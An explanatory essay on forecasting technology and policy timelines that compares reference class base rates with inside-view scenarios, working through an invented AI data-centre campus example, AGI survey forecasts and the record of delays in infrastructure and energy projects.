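# Forecasting technology and policy timelines when base rates and scenarios disagree

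## Base rates, scenarios and the question each one answers

A timeline forecast gives probabilities for when something will happen, such as a power plant opening, a law taking effect, or a machine becoming able to do a job that people do now. Some forecasters look at how similar cases turned out in the past. Others study the plans and causes in the current case and reason forward to a date. For many questions the two methods give roughly the same answer. For questions about artificial intelligence they often conflict, because large projects and new laws have tended to arrive late, while a growing number of detailed accounts of the near future describe AI doing much of the work that caused those delays.

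Suppose, using invented figures, that on 1 January 2027 a company announces an AI data-centre campus with a capacity of 1 gigawatt (GW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and promises full operation in 24 months. A forecaster who works from the record of comparable projects might assume that they took one and a half times as long as planned. That delay ratio (actual duration divided by planned duration) of 1.5 puts full operation at 36 months, on 1 January 2030. A colleague expects AI systems to draw up the electrical designs, fill in the permit applications and schedule the crews. He assumes this will cut four months from the plan, which puts full operation on 1 September 2028. Both forecasters calculated correctly from their assumptions, but their dates are sixteen months apart.

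The forecaster with the delay ratio took the outside view, which means she predicted from the outcomes of similar cases. Those cases are her reference class, and the base rate is how often or how late something happened among them. Her colleague took the inside view and predicted from the details and causes of the case itself. If he writes his reasoning out as a dated chain of events, each causing the next, he has a scenario. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of rapid automation, is the best-known example in this field. A scenario describes one way the future could go, and its author may think it likely or may give it a one-in-ten chance, so the dates alone are not a forecast.

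### The textbook that was two years away

The distinction goes back to a committee at the Hebrew University that was writing a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalled it some fifty years later, in a 2023 interview that the economics blog Conversable Economist reproduces. The work was going well, and Kahneman had everyone write down separately how long the group would take to hand a completed textbook to the Ministry of Education. All the answers fell between one and a half and two and a half years.

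One member was an expert on curricula, and Kahneman asked him how other groups had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished. He could not think of any that had finished in less than seven or eight years, and he said few had taken more than ten. Kahneman then asked how this group compared with the others, and the expert said it was slightly below average.

The curriculum expert already knew how similar projects had gone when he wrote down his own estimate, but he did not use that knowledge until somebody asked him about those projects. Kahneman admits that he did not act on the answer either. The expert's evidence was thin by the standards of a proper reference class, since it came from one man's memory and not a list of projects, but with a gap between two years and eight, better evidence would hardly have changed the conclusion. His answer also contained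 two base rates, how long finished projects took and how many finished at all, and a forecaster who asks only about the first will leave out the failures.

### Whose plan it is

In the 1970s Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky named this pattern the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own plans will take despite knowing that similar plans ran late. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured it in 37 psychology students who were finishing their theses. On average, the students expected to need 33.9 days, or 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They actually took 55.5 days on average. In another study, students named the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing a project of their own. Only 13%, 19% and 45% of them, respectively, had finished by those dates.

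People can know their own record and still forecast too optimistically. Canadian taxpayers surveyed in 1997 mailed their tax forms about a week later than they had predicted. They accurately remembered how late they had been in earlier years but expected that year to go better.

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take. When onlookers predict how long someone else will take, they tend to overestimate.

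In the campus example, the planning fallacy applies to the developer, whose 24 months is a forecast of its own work. The developer also has lenders and customers to win over, which is a second reason to give a short date. (One experiment found that the optimism disappeared when people made their predictions anonymously, so some of it may be meant to impress others.) The scenario's author is not building anything, so the planning fallacy is a poor objection to his date. It is a better objection if he started from the developer's 24 months and subtracted, because his date then includes the developer's optimism. It also has some merit if he works at a company building the automation he is counting on, because he is then forecasting his own side's work on that step.

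The observer finding does not show that his date is too late, either. It comes from experiments on personal tasks, such as a student's thesis, which are very different from a campus with a grid connection. It does count against a forecaster who relies on a general feeling that these projects always drag on, but not against one who takes the outside view using recorded durations, because those are not an onlooker's guesses.

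### Capability, deployment and transformation

Two forecasts must be about the same event before anyone can say which is better, and forecasts about AI very often are not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The definitions range from systems that can do "most economically valuable work" to AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

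Sarma and colleagues also separate three stages, which is more useful than any of the definitions. Capability means that a system able to do the task exists, probably inside the company that made it. Deployment means that people use it for the task at scale. Transformation means that the economy or society has measurably changed as a result. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

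The length of the gaps between stages is uncertain. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. But ChatGPT, which needed no new wiring, had 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI system might help with its own deployment. A scenario's author can therefore reasonably dispute the use of electrification's lag as a base rate, but still needs to argue for a shorter one.

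The same person can expect large changes at one stage and small changes at another. In a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Tetlock (2026) and his co-authors collected forecasts from academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030, but also expected the American economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, compared with a typical medium-run baseline of 2.0%. A reader who saw only the growth forecasts could wrongly conclude that the respondents were sceptical about AI.

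For the campus, capability would be an AI system that can produce an electrical design good enough for an engineer to sign. Deployment would be utilities, permit offices and contractors using such systems on ordinary projects. Transformation would be a fall in construction times across the industry. Automation can help finish this campus sooner only if the people working on it are using these systems well before 2029, on the tasks that delay it. A laboratory demonstration is evidence of capability, but the remaining steps need separate support.

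### How far the definition moves the date

The most quoted timelines come from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When asked instead about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, they gave a combined forecast that reached 50% in 2116.

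An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Strangely, the same pool of researchers put the two events 69 years apart, even though both questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what accounts for the gap, but that if the two questions describe one event, the difference must come from the framing. They also note that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, and that the question about all occupations came after a series about particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver. In the 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues added that some respondents may have read full automation as adoption despite the wording.

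The framing of a question can double the forecast time to an event. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and gave the years, while the other half received fixed years and gave the probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, defined identically for both groups, the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away.

AI Impacts, the project behind the surveys, ran another round in December 2024 with 1,580 respondents (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). According to the Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), the date for all tasks moved to 2042 and the date for all occupations to 2098. The gap shrank to 56 years, still without a clear explanation. The article adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies publish less and less at the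 venues from which the survey drew its sample. AI Impacts' reanalysis of the earlier round, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that people have reported the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations. It combines the two into one estimate, partly to leave less room for picking the convenient one.

Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models did the primary drafting of the RAND report, while people directed, checked and revised it. The report's survey dates match the paper by Grace and colleagues, but its descriptions of those dates sometimes do not. The summary says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out. A later chapter presents the 69-year gap with an older survey's less demanding definition of machine intelligence (doing most professions as well as a typical human). Whether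 a model or a person introduced these errors, readers should check any number they take from the report against the work it cites.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts, collected in April and May 2026 from the institute's standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting events). The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of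 2047.

It is easy to overlook that the 2050 date is conditional. The experts gave the condition an 80% chance of being met and, if it is met, a 50% chance by 2050, which implies about a 40% chance overall. Their other conditional answers, a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, put the unconditional even-odds date near 2057. This is rough arithmetic on medians, but it makes the headline date about seven years later.

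The other peculiarity is that panellists predict what the panel will say. A comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, records a correction to one result, which the institute had reported as a plain probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to judge the state of AI by then to be closest to the rapid scenario. The two claims differ because a forecaster who was certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would also be certain that the majority would not.

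Metaculus, a website that aggregates forecasts from thousands of people, gives a much earlier date. Sarma and colleagues report that its median forecast for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026, down from about 2070 in 2020, and that its criteria set a lower bar than many definitions do. This figure is second-hand and changes from week to week, so the question page is the best source for both the current median and the criteria.

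Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, gives the earliest date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him in November 2026 as expecting the intelligence explosion in 2027. This is a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, so that progress becomes many times faster. His group also forecasts an automated coder, roughly a system that could take over the programming at an AI company. This narrower event would normally come first, and the 2027 date is not a forecast for it.

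| Forecast | Event | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| AI Impacts survey of December 2024, from Portfolio | The same two events | 2042 and 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, given that this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
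| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, early 2026, from Sarma and colleagues | AGI by the site's own criteria | About 2033 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026, from Mother Jones | Intelligence explosion | 2027 (his expectation, with no stated odds) |

### Which gaps are disagreements

The dates in the last column span almost ninety years. The widest gap, from 2047 to 2116, is within a single survey, so much of the span does not reflect disagreement between people. The Metaculus and expert panel dates differ partly because Metaculus sets a lower bar and partly because different people answer. We can't tell how much each factor contributes until both groups answer the same question. The dates also depend on when people were asked. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, so a difference between an answer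 from 2023 and one from late 2026 may show only that people have changed their minds.

Matching dates can also hide disagreement. The researchers of 2023 and the superforecasters of 2026 both give 2047, but for different events. The researchers meant machines that can do everything, including plumbing and surgery, more cheaply than people. The superforecasters meant a system for non-physical work that may cost five times as much as a person. They gave the same year for an easier event, so they expected slower progress than the researchers did, despite having seen over two more years of it.

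Forecasts must use the same wording and the same deadline to reveal a real disagreement. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, found that 91% of its staff and 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The two groups disagree about capability, though the result doesn't show whether the staff know more or have talked each other into it. The study also found that over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030. This gap is not the same kind of disagreement, because each person was thinking of a different job. A programmer and a nurse could give opposite answers while agreeing about everything AI will do.

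The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a cleaner case because a measurement will show whose forecast was closest. Its members forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

Kokotajlo's disagreement with the surveyed researchers also looks real, although their forecasts are worded somewhat differently. In 2023 the median researcher gave only a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence. Kokotajlo expects the feedback loop to begin before most of them expected machines to reach that level. Part of the gap exists because the forecasts concern different events, since AI research can speed up while machines still cannot install wiring.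 The rest is a dispute about how quickly AI accelerates its own development, and better definitions will not settle it.

### The question about the campus

Kahneman made mistakes later in that committee room, but he began with a well-defined question. He asked when the group would hand a completed text to the Ministry, an event that either has happened or has not, rather than when the book would be "done". The campus forecast needs an equally definite question, so both forecasters have to answer whether the campus will have at least 1 GW operating on 1 January 2029.

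The rule for resolving it has to cover the awkward cases in advance. "Operating" here means that the equipment is installed, has power and is available for work. A campus with 800 megawatts running resolves as no, regardless of how a press release describes it. A finished building waiting for its grid connection and a project the developer has abandoned also resolve as no. Power from turbines on the site counts as much as power from the grid. A campus that opens on time counts whether or not AI helped, and extensive use of AI doesn't make up for opening late.

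Neither forecaster has answered this yet. The assumed delay ratio of 1.5 describes how late a typical project runs, but the answer depends on the share of projects that finish on time, which could be one in twenty or one in four with the same typical delay. She needs the share of comparable projects that reached full capacity by their planned date, with cancelled projects included in the total. Her colleague's date of 1 September 2028 holds only if his scenario comes true. He still has to estimate how likely the scenario is, and how likely the campus is to be ready both if the scenario happens and if it does not.

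## Building a forecast from similar past projects

The forecaster who takes the outside view on the campus still needs the share of comparable projects that reached full capacity on time. Forecasters usually find it through reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's cost or duration from the recorded outcomes of similar projects, called the reference class. She assumes the campus will run into about as much trouble as those projects did, so she doesn't have to foresee the specific cause of a delay, such as a failed transformer or a slow permit.

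*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a method in which the forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. In the early 2000s, the British government began to correct the budgets of large transport projects with figures from Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar.

Suppose she finds ten finished data-centre campuses with reliable records. Their delay ratios, all invented, are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.6 and 4.0. They replace the single ratio of 1.5 she assumed at the start.

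### Which projects belong

Flyvbjerg wants a reference class broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for its projects to be comparable, and these aims conflict. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) uses only 25 projects and excludes any that started before 1993, because planners worked differently then. A forecaster who thinks AI has changed construction just as much could exclude every campus finished before 2026 on the same grounds, and might have no projects left to compare.

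The planned durations in the class must also be comparable to the developer's 24 months, which run from the announcement. Estimates usually improve as a project goes on. A schedule written when construction starts, after the permits and the grid agreement are signed, leaves out much of what can go wrong. If she took her ten planned durations from schedules written at that point, her ratios would probably be too low for this campus. She should also check whether the plans included spare time, because ratios calculated from plans without it will overcorrect a plan that has it.

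Well-documented projects are probably not typical either. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) gives several reasons to expect that such projects did better than the rest. An organisation that keeps careful data is likely to manage other things carefully too, and managers of projects that went badly have little reason to share their figures. Abandoned projects are the extreme case. The example assumes that her search found none, but two abandoned campuses would have made the on-time share two in twelve, or 17%.

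### The ten outcomes

Multiplying each ratio by the planned 24 months gives ten possible durations for the new campus.

| Delay ratio (invented) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months for a 24-month plan | 21.6 | 24 | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.2 | 36 | 40.8 | 48 | 62.4 | 96 |

Two of the ten finished within the planned time, so her first answer to the campus question is 20%. The median ratio of actual to planned time is 1.4, halfway between 1.3 and 1.5, which gives about 34 months, or October 2029. The mean ratio is 1.73, which gives about 42 months, or June 2030. Eight of the ten took no more than twice as long as planned, so the 80th percentile is 48 months, or 1 January 2031.

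The 20% depends on the project with a ratio of 1.0. If somebody rounded that ratio down from 1.02, the project finished about two weeks late on a 24-month plan, and the on-time share is 10%. For a question with a deadline, she should check the projects' actual dates.

Even with perfect records, ten projects reveal little about the underlying rate. A common way to express this is Wilson's 95% interval, which contains every true on-time share *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 20%:

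|0.2 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10)

Solving for *p* gives a range from about 6% to 51%. The record is therefore consistent with almost every campus being late or with half being on time. Twenty successes in a hundred would narrow the range to between 13% and 29%. The formula assumes that the projects are independent. If five of the ten campuses waited for transformers from the same factory, those five are closer to one observation than to five.

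She still has to give a single probability, and 20% is reasonable. Someone who started out thinking every rate was equally likely would say 25%, which is what you get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The gap between the two estimates is much smaller than the width of the interval.

### What one terrible project does to the average

The mean is eight months later than the median, mostly because of the campus that took four times as long as planned. Without it, the mean of the other nine would fall by six months to 35.5 months, while the median would move by only 2.4 months. If that campus had taken eight times as long as planned, the mean would rise to 51 months and the median would not change.

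A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are much more common than in the bell-shaped normal distribution. Ten projects are too few to establish a fat tail, but there is good evidence that the costs of IT projects have one. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) found that 16% of the projects in their sample exceeded their budgets by 76% or more, a threshold they set with a standard rule for outliers. They compare this with 0.7% for a normal distribution, but that figure counts outliers at both ends. Only about 0.35% would be at the high end, so the difference is even larger than their comparison suggests.

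When delays have a fat tail, a small sample will often contain no extreme delay, and its mean will then be too low. A sample that includes one, like hers, may have a mean that is too high. The median varies less from sample to sample, and it is the right figure for a date that a project has even odds of meeting. The mean matters to someone who pays for every month of delay, so a lender financing many such campuses should budget for an average delay of about 17.5 months each, rather than the median of 9.6.

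### How far to trust a feeling about this campus

So far she has treated the campus as an average member of its class. People who know a project well usually have a feeling about how it compares with the rest of its class. Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* shows that people make numerical predictions as extreme as their impression of the case, with little regard for how accurately such impressions predict. Someone very impressed by a plan will forecast a very good result, even if impressive plans have turned out only slightly better than others.

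Their correction, from Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), keeps part of the impression. The authors thought that the intuitions of knowledgeable people contain useful information and go wrong in predictable ways, as a chapter summary for *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1982) puts it, so that the task is to improve them. The forecaster starts from the class average and moves towards the intuitive estimate only as far as such estimates have deserved in the past:

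corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between earlier estimates of this kind and their outcomes. The forecast equals the class average if those estimates had no relation to the outcomes (*r* = 0), and the intuitive estimate if they predicted the outcomes perfectly (*r* = 1).

Suppose an experienced engineer looks at the ten records and the campus plans and expects 28 months. The class average is 41.5 months. With an assumed *r* of 0.3, the corrected estimate is 41.5 − 0.3 × 13.5, or about 37 months. With an *r* of 0.8, it would be about 31 months. Most engineers have no record of past predictions to calculate *r* from, and a high value is hard to defend without one.

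The order of the steps matters. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), Flyvbjerg, Massimo Garbuio and Dan Lovallo have the decision maker lay out the distribution before judging where the new project falls in it. An engineer who has not seen the ten outcomes may say 28 months for a project he considers average, because he expects all campus projects to go well. The formula would then treat that general optimism as evidence that this campus will finish sooner than average.

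The range of the forecast needs correcting too. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) describes reference class forecasting as moving the best guess towards the class average and widening the interval around it to match that of the class. The engineer might be confident of something between 26 and 32 months, but the ten past projects, leaving out the fastest and the slowest, imply a range of 24 to 62 months. The corrected 37 months is only an average, so it doesn't by itself change the 20% chance of being on time.

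### When an adjustment is justified

Every developer can name differences between its own project and the ones that failed, such as a better contractor or a friendlier county. Flyvbjerg would allow a smaller correction only if the managers have evidence that they estimate significantly better than their colleagues in the reference class did, and a larger one if the evidence shows that they estimate worse. By the same test, an experienced contractor is a reason to shift the campus forecast if past campuses with experienced contractors were less late.

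The consultants Ove Arup first put the method into practice in October 2004, when they reviewed the business case for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism, which brought the total to about £320 million. Among 46 past rail projects, half had exceeded their budgets by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. Arup added those percentages to the base cost, which gave a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80% chance. The official guidance allowed a smaller correction if a promoter could show that it had reduced the risks. Arup thought the case for a smaller correction was weak, and suspected that even the full one was too small because the tram was at an earlier stage than the guidance assumed.

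The colleague who expects AI to speed up the campus is also proposing an adjustment. If none of the ten past projects used AI in the way he describes, they cannot show whether the adjustment is justified. He may still be right, but his evidence has to come from outside those projects.

### A different class gives a different answer

The campus is a data centre, a large construction project, a power project and a private investment. Each of these classes has its own record of delay, and a forecaster can't tell from the arithmetic which one to use. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem.

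*Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define “Similar”*, a May 2026 post by a practitioner, summarises a test of how much the grouping of past projects matters for American mass transit. Planners usually group projects by administrative labels such as light rail or metro. The practitioner instead used a clustering algorithm to group them by track length, number of stations, share of track underground and rolling stock. The algorithm was not given costs or delays, because the groups would then have been based on the outcomes being forecast. Different groupings produced different distributions of cost and delay and called for different reserves. The post gives no figures, so the differences may have been large or small. It also doesn't report whether any grouping forecast better than the usual labels. Testing that would require predicting outcomes for projects that were not used to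 form the groups.

The effect can quickly become serious, as the campus example shows. Suppose that five of the ten past campuses had a signed grid agreement when their developers announced them, and that their ratios were 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.7. The five without an agreement had ratios of 1.2, 1.5, 2.0, 2.6 and 4.0. The narrower class gives a 40% chance of being on time and a median of 26 months if the new campus has an agreement, or a 0% chance and a median of 48 months if it doesn't.

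Five projects are too few to justify a forecast of zero. Even if grid agreements had no effect on punctuality, both on-time campuses would fall in the same group of five 44% of the time. There is an obvious physical reason for a grid agreement to help, so the forecaster might reasonably move part of the way from 20% towards 40%. She would have much less reason to do so if she had tried a dozen ways of splitting the reference class and kept the most striking one.

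Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) found the same trade-off in *Reference class forecasting*, their review of 61 articles. One team they cite studied 52 projects and found that matching on more properties made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because fewer projects matched. Other researchers keep the broad class and give more weight to the most similar projects. For the campus, this would mean keeping all ten ratios and giving more weight to the five with a matching grid situation. The forecaster still has to choose the weights, but she doesn't have to discard half of her evidence.

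### "Our project is different"

Some people reject every reference class because they believe their project is unique. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors use the term "uniqueness bias" for the tendency to see one's project as more unusual than it is. They asked the managers of 219 finished IT projects to rate, from one to ten, how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Each additional point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. The predicted risk of an extreme overrun was 1% at the bottom of the scale and 37% at the top.

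The researchers then found precedents for all 59 projects with ratings of seven or more. One manager in the Czech Republic had given the top rating to a standard warehouse software package that his company already ran at nearly a thousand other sites.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that the bias probably harms projects, but their evidence is weak. Managers rated their projects after finishing them, and those whose budgets had doubled had a good reason to remember their projects as unique. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out statistically. The finding is also hard to apply to a forecast of the campus date, because perceived uniqueness had no detectable relationship with delay among the 108 projects with schedule data.

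Reference class forecasting is harder to use when a project has few precedents. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) argues that the method does not apply to radically different nuclear designs. A Swedish official still found some use for it when he had to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's reactors, a kind of project hardly anyone had done before. His consultants had given him a lower risk of overrun than Flyvbjerg had recorded for ordinary roads and railways. The official thought this absurd and proposed using the transport figures as a minimum.

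A forecaster who finds no finished campuses of 1 GW could similarly use delays at smaller data centres as a floor, on the assumption that a bigger and less familiar project will be at least as late. The colleague with the scenario would object that this assumes novelty can only add delay. That was a safe assumption for dismantling reactors, but he thinks the AI that helps to build this campus will speed it up. The floor isn't evidence against him, because it assumes the point he disputes.

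### Tests of the method

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined what happened after Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for large public projects in 2003. An earlier review for the Treasury had found an average cost overrun of 38% across 50 large public projects from the previous twenty years. Park found an average overrun of 5% across 39 large transport projects that the government approved after the change and that finished before 2019.

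The two groups also differed in other ways. The earlier group included many kinds of public procurement, while the later one included only transport. Park had only the published averages for the earlier projects because the government no longer held the records. The later group excluded cancelled projects and any cost increases before the design was complete.

The method also raises budgets, so an overrun can shrink even when the project's cost doesn't change. A road that costs £120 million is 20% over a budget of £100 million but only 4% over a budget of £115 million. This is a success because the method is meant to improve the estimate, but it means the fall from 38% to 5% is not a saving. The individual forecasts were still poor, since the 39 projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over it.

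Park added 68 American transport projects from the same years to account for any general improvement in construction or estimating. The American planners used Monte Carlo simulation, which gives each uncertain item a range of values and simulates the project many times. Their average overrun was 8%. They had set budgets that should have been sufficient 70% of the time, but only 53% of the projects stayed within them. British planners had aimed for 50% and reached 62%. Park counts the extra 12 points as outperformance, but for a forecaster they are an error on the cautious side. With 39 British projects, that error could easily be due to chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the American shortfall of 17 points.

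The American average also makes the headline result less impressive. Park chose the United States partly because earlier research had found no significant difference between British and American projects. If American projects also ran 38% over budget before 2003, their overruns fell to 8% without reference class forecasting, and most of the British improvement could have happened without it too. Park has no earlier American figures to check this. The comparison supports the claim that corrected budgets were about right on average, but it is much weaker evidence of how much the method caused the improvement.

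These figures all concern cost, but the campus question is about time. The British corrections also began with cost, and *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* later extended them to schedules and benefits. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared the method with Monte Carlo simulation and with earned value management, which extrapolates from the progress so far. They report that reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time.

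Their comparison used a single construction project and four classes of past projects, ranging from construction in general to office finishing. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, the method beat the alternatives only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. It also scored well for stability, but this is unsurprising because nobody revises the forecast after the first day. A second study by the same pair, covering 23 completed projects, also favoured the method.

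Not every test has come out this way. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Fridgeirsson of 110 transport projects in Iceland, which found no urgent need for the road administration to switch methods. Its existing method already drew on data from past years and seemed to work well enough, and its errors were small to begin with. This result makes sense if the benefit comes from using past data, because planners who already do so have less to gain.

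Another study in the review suggests the method is most useful early in a project. Among 420 public buildings in Turkey, it gave the most accurate cost forecasts before the design stage, while statistical models of the individual project did better once detailed estimates existed. An announcement comes very early in a project, so the outside view should be relatively strong for the campus on 1 January 2027 and lose some of its advantage as details of the actual schedule become available.

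### Bias or honest error

Researchers agree that large projects tend to overrun, but they disagree about why. Flyvbjerg blames bias. Some planners are sincerely optimistic, and others deliberately understate costs to get their projects approved, which he calls strategic misrepresentation. He argues that if poor data and models were the problem, the errors would average out near zero and shrink as methods improved. In his transport data, costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45% for rail and 20% for roads, and forecast accuracy did not improve in 70 years.

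The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because honest errors can also point in one direction. Suppose a campus can't open until ten deliveries have arrived, and each has an independent 90% chance of being on time. The chance that all ten are on time is only 35%. A planner could estimate each delivery's chance correctly, forget to multiply the probabilities, and look just as biased as one who had lied. The lack of improvement is stronger evidence of lying, because planners who wanted accurate forecasts should have noticed the mistake after 70 years of repeating it.

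The construction researcher Peter Love and his colleagues put more weight on complexity, uncertainty and the limits of human forecasting. They point out that some estimators are too pessimistic, and that large projects rely on teams, whose members may correct one another. In 2018 Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui called Flyvbjerg's findings "fake news" and compared his group to Machiavelli.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's more useful objections concern measurement. They say that Flyvbjerg's group overstates overruns by measuring them against the budget at the time of the decision to build, and they would use the later budget, at the signing of the contract. They also say that Flyvbjerg's original sample of 258 transport projects is not representative of transport projects in general.

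Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the right starting point depends on the question. The contract budget works for judging a contractor, but people deciding whether to build need to know how reliable the earlier figure was. This seems right to me for decision makers, and it also applies to anyone forecasting from an announcement.

They say they pointed out the problem with the sample in 2002, and that it probably makes their overrun figures too low, for the reasons that apply to any collection of well-kept records. Those reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured the missing projects.

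The two camps are closer than their language in 2018 suggests. Love later argued in an article with Lavagnon Ika and Jeffrey Pinto that bias and error together explain overruns better than either does alone. Pinto also co-wrote the 2025 review with Chantal Cantarelli, who had signed Flyvbjerg's reply.

A forecaster can use the ten delay ratios without settling the dispute, provided that whatever made those projects late is also present in the new one. The cause matters when something has changed. If deliberate understatement is the main problem, she should ask who produced the 24-month estimate and what they stood to gain. An independent engineer's estimate would need a smaller correction. She should also watch for developers who know that lenders add 40% to every schedule, since they can announce a shorter one to compensate, and the old ratios will then be too low. If complexity is the main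 problem, the developer's motives matter less, and she should look at how many separate approvals and deliveries the project depends on and how often the design is likely to change.

The two explanations also lead to different expectations about automation. Suppose AI can cut four months from the plan. If delays come mostly from pressure to impress customers, the developer may announce 20 months instead of 24 and then run late by the usual proportion. At the median ratio of 1.4, the campus would take 28 months, which is almost six months faster than before but still eight months late. If delays come mostly from complexity, AI that coordinates deliveries and catches design errors could lower the ratio, and past ratios would then overstate the delay.

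## How late power and data-centre projects run

The ten delay ratios in the campus example are invented, so a forecaster assessing a real campus would have to replace them. Because hardly any gigawatt campuses exist yet, she would have to use data from smaller data centres and the power projects that supply them.

### Power plants and power lines

Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University compared plans with results for 662 energy projects built in 83 countries between 1936 and 2024. According to Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls*, nuclear plants in their data took on average 64% longer than planned and geothermal plants 58.8% longer, while solar projects finished close to schedule. The delay ratios are therefore about 1.6 for nuclear and geothermal and 1.0 for solar.

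Cost overruns followed a different pattern from delays. Nuclear plants went 102.5% over budget on average, hydropower 36.7%, geothermal 20.7% and fossil-fuel plants 9.7%, while solar and transmission lines came in slightly under budget. Geothermal plants were almost as late as nuclear plants, but their average cost overrun was only a fifth as large. Cost figures alone for dams or transmission lines are therefore not a reliable guide to their delays.

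These averages don't show what share of projects finished on time. Projects with bigger budgets seem to have had larger percentage cost overruns. The average project cost 40.6% more than planned, but the 662 projects together cost about two-thirds more, and expensive projects count for more in that total.

Boston University's *Investment Risk for Energy Infrastructure Construction Is Highest for Nuclear Power Plants* also reports that the average project took almost two years longer than planned. Adding those two years to the campus's 24 months would be a mistake, because reactors and dams have much longer planned schedules. It is safer to multiply the 24 months by the overrun ratios.

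Records of finished projects also omit transmission lines that were never built. The lines in the study were built on budget, but American companies completed only 322 miles of high-voltage line in 2024, against an annual federal target of 5,000 miles. The developer of a campus that needs a new line has to consider whether anyone will start building it.

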